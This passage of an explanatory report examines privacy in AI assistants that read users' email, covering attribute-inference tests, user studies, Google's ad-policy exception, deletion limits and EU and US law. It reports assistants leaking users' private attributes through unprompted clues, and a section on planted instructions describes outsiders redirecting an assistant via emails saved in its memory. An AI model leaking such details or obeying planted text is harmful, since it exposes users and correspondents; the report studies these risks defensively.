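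Other changes helped less. Under the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced how often it named the attribute from 18.1% of cases to 4.9%, but leakage fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. Under the privacy prompt, removing the name of the attribute from the stored records made little difference (20.6%, compared with 21.0%). A list of someone's insulin and glucose monitors reveals diabetes even if the word "diabetes" never appears. Replacing the records with a bare statement such as "has type 1 diabetes" reduced leakage to 14.0%, perhaps because it gave the assistant fewer details to use.

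The gap between naming and guessing depends partly on the definition of naming. A reply counted as naming an attribute only if it contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetes" or "Jewish". A reply that mentioned carrying insulin or keeping kosher counted as leaving a clue, although most readers would take it as a plain statement. The second model was also told to look for private attributes. A hotel clerk probably wouldn't bother, but a company that processes its incoming mail with a language model could do so at little cost. The test counts only correct guesses, so it doesn't measure the harm from wrong ones.

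Many of the clues came from requests that the assistant had added unprompted, much like the unwanted personal touches in over-personalised answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without explaining why. They also propose using a separate model to remove clues from the draft, filtering out unneeded memories before drafting, and asking the user to approve replies that might reveal something. They haven't tested these ideas. Filtering has some indirect support, because deciding in a separate step whether to use a preference reduced misuse in tests by Jang and colleagues.

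### How well people foresee an inference

Asking for approval works only if users can recognise what a message reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond PII* with 240 US adults. Each participant read four short, artificial online comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Every comment revealed one of the eight.

Participants rated the revealed attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from choosing at random among the five ratings. They did best when a text revealed the writer's location (67%) and worst when it revealed an occupation (21%). They were better at recognising what a text didn't reveal. A combined score that also gave credit for this was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers.

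The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. The table shows how often that worked:

| Who rewrote the text | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT, with a simple prompt | 50% |
| Rescriber, replacing personal details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, making personal details more general | 12% |

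Rescriber is designed to remove explicit personal information, not for this task. Its figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found something to change.

In one text, the writer said that people respected them more because they gave people rides, which suggested that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the wording but still mentioned the rides, so the job could still be inferred. ChatGPT's rewrite left out the driving altogether. In a sample of 124 participants' rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time, while replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

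People may be better at judging what their own messages reveal than what a stranger's comments reveal. But rewriting messages can't do much to protect an existing mailbox, because its owner has already sent half of them and other people wrote the rest.

### Which inferences users accept

Many users don't mind an assistant drawing conclusions about them. Monteiro and colleagues adapted Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model to read exported ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users explored the results, and each rated about 12 inferences. The users picked half of these themselves, and the software picked the other half from the more sensitive inferences.

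Participants' comfort averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Intrusive inferences averaged 3.17 for comfort when they were unsurprising but only 1.74 when they were surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

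Participants didn't find every accurate inference acceptable. Of the 166 they considered accurate, they thought 23 weren't useful for the system to know. One person who mainly used ChatGPT for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. False inferences caused discomfort too. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in as a fact about the user.

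Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants were more protective of inferences about relationships than about interests.

They wanted more control than a delete button provides:

- They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences.
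- Some were willing to let the system keep a true inference, but only if they could restrict who used it.
- They wanted inferences from a temporary task to expire.
- Before an inference went to a third party, they wanted to be asked.

Seeing the messages behind an inference helped them decide which of these to do. However, Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for every action could become a burden.

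These participants were probably more relaxed about privacy than most people, since most used language models daily and all had agreed to let research software analyse their histories. The group was also small. They had typed most of the material themselves, unlike the contents of a mailbox.

### People who write to the user

Suppose a client emails her architect, Ines, that she is separating from her husband and wants two small flats instead of one house. The client may not know that an assistant reads Ines's mail. She may have legal rights over the assistant's notes about her, but she has no settings page where she could see, correct or delete them. Ines could delete the notes, but she has little reason to check them.

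When users share messages with an assistant, they can also reveal other people's information. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle such information, calls this problem interdependent privacy. It cites a real conversation in which a journalist gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. An assistant connected to a mailbox receives new messages from other people every day without the user having to share each one.

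All three harms can affect correspondents. The assistant can combine a client's emails, calendar invitations and documents to infer something she told nobody. It can mention the separation in a message to the builder. It can also infer something false, and she would have no chance to object.

There has been little research on protecting people who appear in a user's data without using the assistant. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 cases in which an assistant built for one person put someone at risk by involving others. Of the 123 roles that other people played in these cases, only eight were those of people who were in the data but didn't use the assistant. Researchers had built or tested remedies for 27% of all the cases. Proposed remedies for stored information include limiting access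 to what the current task needs, recording where each fact came from, and setting a date to delete it.

Refusing to store anything about other people would make an assistant much less useful. For example, Ines's birthday note to her brother shows that the heavy metal tickets weren't for her. Often the assistant can keep the practical details and leave out the rest. To help with the drawings, it needs to store the fact that the client wants two flats, but not the reason.

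### Stolen profiles and planted instructions

A profile is also a target for thieves. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, describe chat histories as a rich source of people's preferences, habits and secrets. Attackers may obtain this information from indirect signals a system gives off, or get the system to disclose it. A profile is easier for a thief to use than years of email because it summarizes its owner in a few pages, and it may include inferences the owner never wrote down.

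Outsiders can also try to change what an assistant does by putting instructions for it in emails it will read. If the memory system saves those instructions, they can affect later conversations even after the user has deleted the email. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite studies in which people other than the owner redirected an agent's later actions through its memory. Outside text can also enter a profile by accident, as happened when the General User Model misread a phishing email.

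It is unclear how often theft or planted instructions affect ordinary users, because the evidence comes mainly from experiments and security tests, which show only that attacks can succeed. Researchers have tested several safeguards, including giving the assistant access only to what it needs, requiring approval for consequential actions, and recording where each instruction came from. Such a record would let a user see, for example, that a preference in their profile came from a stranger's email.

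## Permissions, advertising and the law on profiles

Ines may be happy for an assistant to find a concert receipt when she asks what she is doing on Saturday, but less happy if the company uses the receipt to train a model or choose her ads. The ChatGPT users Monteiro and colleagues studied were similarly wary of advertisers. Companies write separate rules for answering, training and advertising, although all three uses can start from the same mailbox search.

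### Google's promise and its exception

In 2017 Google announced in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* that it would no longer use or scan the content of free consumer Gmail accounts to personalise ads, a rule it already applied to paying business customers. The promise covered only advertising, so Google could still process messages for other purposes, such as filtering spam.

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026, with the feature off by default. Woodward said users could choose whether to turn it on and which apps to link, and could turn it off at any time. *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes the same choice for paying subscribers who want to link Gmail and Photos to Google's conversational search.

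Google's advertising rule hadn't changed at that point, but information from emails could already reach its ad system indirectly. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* pointed out that Google saved AI answers in a record called Search Services History and used that record to personalise ads. The record would include answers that drew on Gmail. When asked whether Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads outside AI Mode, a spokesperson replied "that's not the case today".

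Google changed its *Privacy Policy* on 16 October 2026. The earlier version ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, compared the two versions and found that Google had added an exception, which begins "unless you choose to make data from these services available". The exception applies when a user shares that data with other Google services that support personalised ads.

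*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compares the policy with Google's help pages as they stood on 1 November. For Ines, the position would be as follows:

- If she has never connected Gmail or Photos to Search or Gemini, the old rule still applies. Google doesn't use her messages or pictures to personalise ads.
- If she has connected them to Search, Google may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them to choose her ads.
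- In both cases, advertisers can't read her inbox, and Google says it doesn't personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

Google also says that it won't base ads "directly" on a user's inbox or photo library. This assurance is narrower than it sounds, because an excerpt is part of the email itself.

A user triggers the exception by connecting Gmail, and connecting it once opens it to all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and News. Someone who connected it in March, when the policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail data, may now see them because of that choice. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, suggests that users can't refuse the ads without giving up Personal Intelligence. Turning off ad personalisation for the whole account would presumably stop them too, but it would also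 affect every other personalised ad.

The new policy is less clear about data connected only to the Gemini app. It lists both Search and Gemini as services that may receive the data, but describes only Search as using it for ads. This distinction may become harder to follow because Google's November update will let users carry context between Gemini and AI Mode. According to Newsroom America, if a user connects Google Wallet, AI Mode can read the linked accounts but can't move or invest money.

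Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* opens with the statement that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads", but the exception for connected services comes further down, so someone who reads only the opening could miss it.

### Answering, training and choosing ads

Suppose Ines asks AI Mode for a restaurant near her hotel in Porto. To answer, Google's system finds the booking in Gmail and summarizes what it needs. The summary can then help train a model, and it can help choose an ad. Google's rules for each use are different:

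| Use | What Google may use | How a user can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Relevant emails, photos and files | Disconnect the app, or turn personalisation off for a chat |
| Training | Prompts, answers, and summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected apps | In Gemini, turn off "Keep Activity"; in Search, don't connect the app |
| Choosing ads | Summaries, excerpts and inferences from apps connected to Search | Disconnect the app from Search |

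Woodward wrote in January that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's inbox or photo library, and that Google trains on "limited info", such as prompts and answers, after filtering out personal data. He gave the example of a licence plate that Gemini had found in a photo, and said Google wouldn't train the model to memorise the number, only to find it when asked.

According to the help pages, Google also trains Gemini on summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected emails, files and transactions. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the whole email. So Google can accurately say that it doesn't train directly on an inbox while training on the text of some messages.

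Human reviewers may also read some of this material. In a help page from before the October change, Google explained that reviewers see a subset of the data AI Mode processes, again including some short emails in full. Google first disconnects the material from the user's account and tries to reduce the personal information in it, except when it is investigating abuse. It also advises users not to connect apps that contain anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Few people could follow that advice with a mailbox, and a client who writes to Ines about her divorce doesn't get to choose which apps Ines connects.

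### The case for access and the case against

Woodward argues mainly that connecting the apps is convenient. While he stood in line at a tyre shop, Gemini identified suitable tyres for his family's van and found its licence plate number. He also argues that this is safer with Google than with a rival, because Google already holds the emails and photos and the user doesn't have to send them to another company. Gemini is meant to show which sources it used, and users can correct it.

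The argument about location is sound in that no additional company holds Ines's mail. But she allows new uses of it and makes her Google account more valuable to a thief. Fortune listed bank notifications and location histories among the information that connected accounts could expose.

Critics mostly object that people can't easily tell what they have agreed to. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East that it was "unacceptable" that it took a journalist's question to find out. The same article noted that Google promoted Personal Intelligence through pop-ups in the Gemini app, so some people may have turned it on without understanding the consequences. An analyst quoted in the article said email is commercially attractive because it reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts what people will buy better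 than their browsing does.

In *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, Sood (2026) accepts that Google isn't automatically scanning everyone's mail for ads, but argues that people may be comfortable with an assistant using their information to help them and not with its use for advertising. A separate switch for advertising would meet much of this objection. Google would lose some ad revenue, but users could keep the kind of personalised help described in the tyre-shop example.

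### What other companies have said

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer assistants that remember things about their users, but they have taken different positions on training and ads. Such terms change often, so the table gives the date of each statement:

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns it off (2025) | Ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the US, which can draw on past chats if the user allows it (February 2026) |
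| Meta | Yes, including chats with Meta AI (2025) | Chats with Meta AI help choose ads, with no separate opt-out (from December 2025) |
| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user turns it off (2024) | No ad targeting from the content of emails or personal files (2025) |
| Anthropic | Only if the user's setting allows it (August 2025) | No ads in Claude (February 2026) |

OpenAI said advertisers would receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of views, and no chats or memories. When Meta began using conversations with its AI to target ads, it excluded those about subjects such as health, religion and politics, and didn't launch the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

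The rules for training on connected email can differ from the rules for chats. In 2025 OpenAI's training setting for individual users also covered information that ChatGPT retrieved from connected apps, so Ines would use the same setting to control training on her questions and on the emails ChatGPT reads to answer them. Anthropic excluded the raw content of connected services from training unless the user copied it into a conversation. Ines could therefore let Anthropic train on her chats without including her raw emails, although Claude's answers in those chats may still repeat parts of them.

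A promise not to show ads doesn't limit how long a company keeps data. Under its August 2025 terms, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training. If the user doesn't, it normally keeps them for 30 days after deletion.

### What each control reaches

By the time Ines wants to remove something, there may be several copies of it. Her concert receipt could be in Gmail, in the saved record of a search, in a memory note and in a training set. Each of Google's controls reaches only some of these:

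| Action | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an app | Stops further access | Answers and summaries already in saved activity |
| Delete the original email | Removes the message from Gmail | Saved activity; Gemini may also take days to reflect the deletion |
| Edit or delete a memory | Changes what the assistant recalls from chats | Connected apps from which it could infer the same thing again |
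| Use a temporary chat | Keeps personalisation out of that conversation | All existing notes and records |
| Delete saved activity | Removes the record of past requests | Data in other services and the effects of earlier training |

On its help pages, Google warns about the first two gaps. It also says it can still use saved Search history for training after the user disconnects the app or deletes the email. The user has to delete that history separately.

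Gemini has a separate Memory setting, which draws on past chats, and Google notes that disconnecting an app doesn't change it. If Ines once asked Gemini about the concert, it could remember her supposed taste in music without any access to Gmail. Google Photos has another list, of facts she has explicitly asked it to remember, and users can view that list and delete each entry.

A temporary chat limits what one conversation adds to the profile, but the company usually keeps the text for a while. In 2025, Google kept these chats for up to 72 hours and OpenAI for up to 30 days, and neither used them for training.

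Deleting a record can't undo the training done on it, because training spreads the effect of each example across the model's weights. Later updates also depend on earlier ones, as Ines's brevity weight from an earlier example shows. Her first choice moved the weight from 0 to 0.50, and an identical second choice moved it to 0.77. Deleting the record of the first choice leaves the weight at 0.77. Subtracting the 0.50 would give 0.27, which is also wrong, since a model trained on the second choice alone would have a weight of 0.50. The second update was smaller only because the first had already happened. To correct the weight, a developer has to retrain without the deleted choice. That is trivial for one weight but takes a great deal of computation for a large language model with billions of them. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, need less computation, but it is hard to check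 that they have worked.

Deleting data from the assistant company's systems does not remove copies held elsewhere. If the assistant has sent Ines's dietary needs to a hotel, the hotel has its own record. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had erased, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September.

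Storing the profile on the user's own computer avoids some of these problems. Microsoft's Recall takes regular screenshots of what a person does on a PC, but only if they opt in, and it keeps the images on the device. Ines could delete such files herself, and no company could use them for training without first collecting them. The protection is weaker if the model runs on another machine, because the assistant has to send it the relevant notes with each request. Local storage also doesn't protect the profile if the computer is stolen while unlocked.

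### Moving a profile to another assistant

Someone who switches assistants faces another cold start unless they transfer their profile. Anthropic has offered a way to do this. The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers, then pastes the text into Claude, which turns it into its own memories.

This works because notes are ordinary text. Personal reward weights and UPSHIFT's directions are harder to transfer to another model because they depend on the one they came from. An assistant trained on a user's edits may not be able to describe what it learned.

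The text can also lose information. If the old assistant writes "likes heavy metal" without mentioning that it guessed this from a receipt, the new one receives a doubtful guess as if it were a fact. A careful user would read the list before pasting it and remove any errors and anything about other people. Moving the profile also creates a second copy, so the user still has to delete the first.

Article 20 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get data they have provided to a company in a reusable format and take it elsewhere, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Regulators read "provided" to include data the company collects by observing the person, such as a search history, but not the conclusions it draws from that data. Ines could therefore demand her messages in a reusable format, but not the inference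 that she likes metal. She could still ask to see that inference under her separate right of access.

### European law on profiles

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests, health or behaviour. An assistant that infers Ines's musical taste from a receipt is clearly profiling her. Saving her instruction never to use bullet points probably isn't profiling, because it doesn't evaluate anything about her, although the note is still personal data.

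Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it, such as consent. People have an unconditional right to object to profiling for direct marketing. They can also object to profiling for other purposes when the company relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, but the company may be able to show that its reasons outweigh theirs.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. For an assistant that reads email, it matters a lot whether the ban also covers facts that the assistant infers but nobody has stated.

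The EU Court of Justice held in August 2022 that data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as a direct statement of that fact. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, to appear online. The name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

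Two later rulings make the principle more relevant to email. In July 2023, in a case about Meta (C-252/21), the court held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. In October 2024, in a case about online pharmacies (C-21/23), it held that an order for medicine is health data even if the customer may be buying it for somebody else. A receipt can therefore fall under the rules even if uncertainty about who the purchase was for makes it weak evidence of the user's preferences.

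By this reasoning, Ines's questions about flour could be health data, and so could much of anyone's inbox. Keeping health out of ad targeting wouldn't be enough to comply, because the assistant processes the same messages when it answers her. Her explicit consent could cover data about her own health but not her client's, and the exemption for purely personal activities wouldn't cover her work email or the company's own processing. No ruling has settled how far the principle applies to assistants. Applied literally, it might make many ordinary email services hard to run.

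Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing the tone of an email isn't such a decision, and showing an ordinary ad seldom is. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can be one if a lender relies heavily on the score. An assistant's profile of a user could raise the same issue if an insurer or employer relied heavily on it.

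The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 gives messages further protection. It requires member states to prohibit the interception, storage or surveillance of communications without the consent of the users concerned. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Gmail was outside the legal category of services covered by the directive, but a new EU telecoms code expanded that category to include such services from December 2020. Because an email has at least two users, it is still debatable whether software can read a delivered message with only the recipient's consent or also needs the sender's.

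In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training material when removing it would take disproportionate effort. These changes would make training on summaries of email easier to justify. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to them and can amend them.

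### California and the courts

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can demand to see them. The law also classes the contents of email as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient. Users can tell a company to use sensitive information only as needed to provide the service, but this right applies only if the company uses the information to infer things about them. A company whose assistant builds a profile from email would find it hard to argue that it doesn't do this.

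Separate California rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and companies that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. They exclude advertising, so they would do little to restrict a concert ad based on Ines's receipt.

Some Asian laws focus more on the right to refuse. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* notes that companies in Taiwan must stop marketing to a person who objects. In mainland China, companies that automate their marketing must offer either an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to decline, though neither this rule nor Taiwan's was written for assistants that read email.

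Plaintiffs in the United States have mostly relied on older wiretapping laws. In *Matera v. Google*, people without Gmail accounts sued Google for scanning the messages they sent to Gmail users. They had never accepted Google's terms, so Google couldn't easily claim that they had consented. In a 2018 settlement, Google agreed not to scan emails for advertising while they were in transit.

A newer case, *Thele v. Google*, was filed in a California federal court in November 2025. The complaint alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant for users of Gmail, Chat and Meet in October without their consent. It relied on a 1967 state law that requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. In November, Google publicly denied reports that it had changed users' settings and said it didn't use Gmail content to train Gemini.

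Google has a better defense against such a claim from Personal Intelligence users, because they chose to connect their mail. Their opt-in is no defense against claims from the people who write to them. Those people are in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Matera*.
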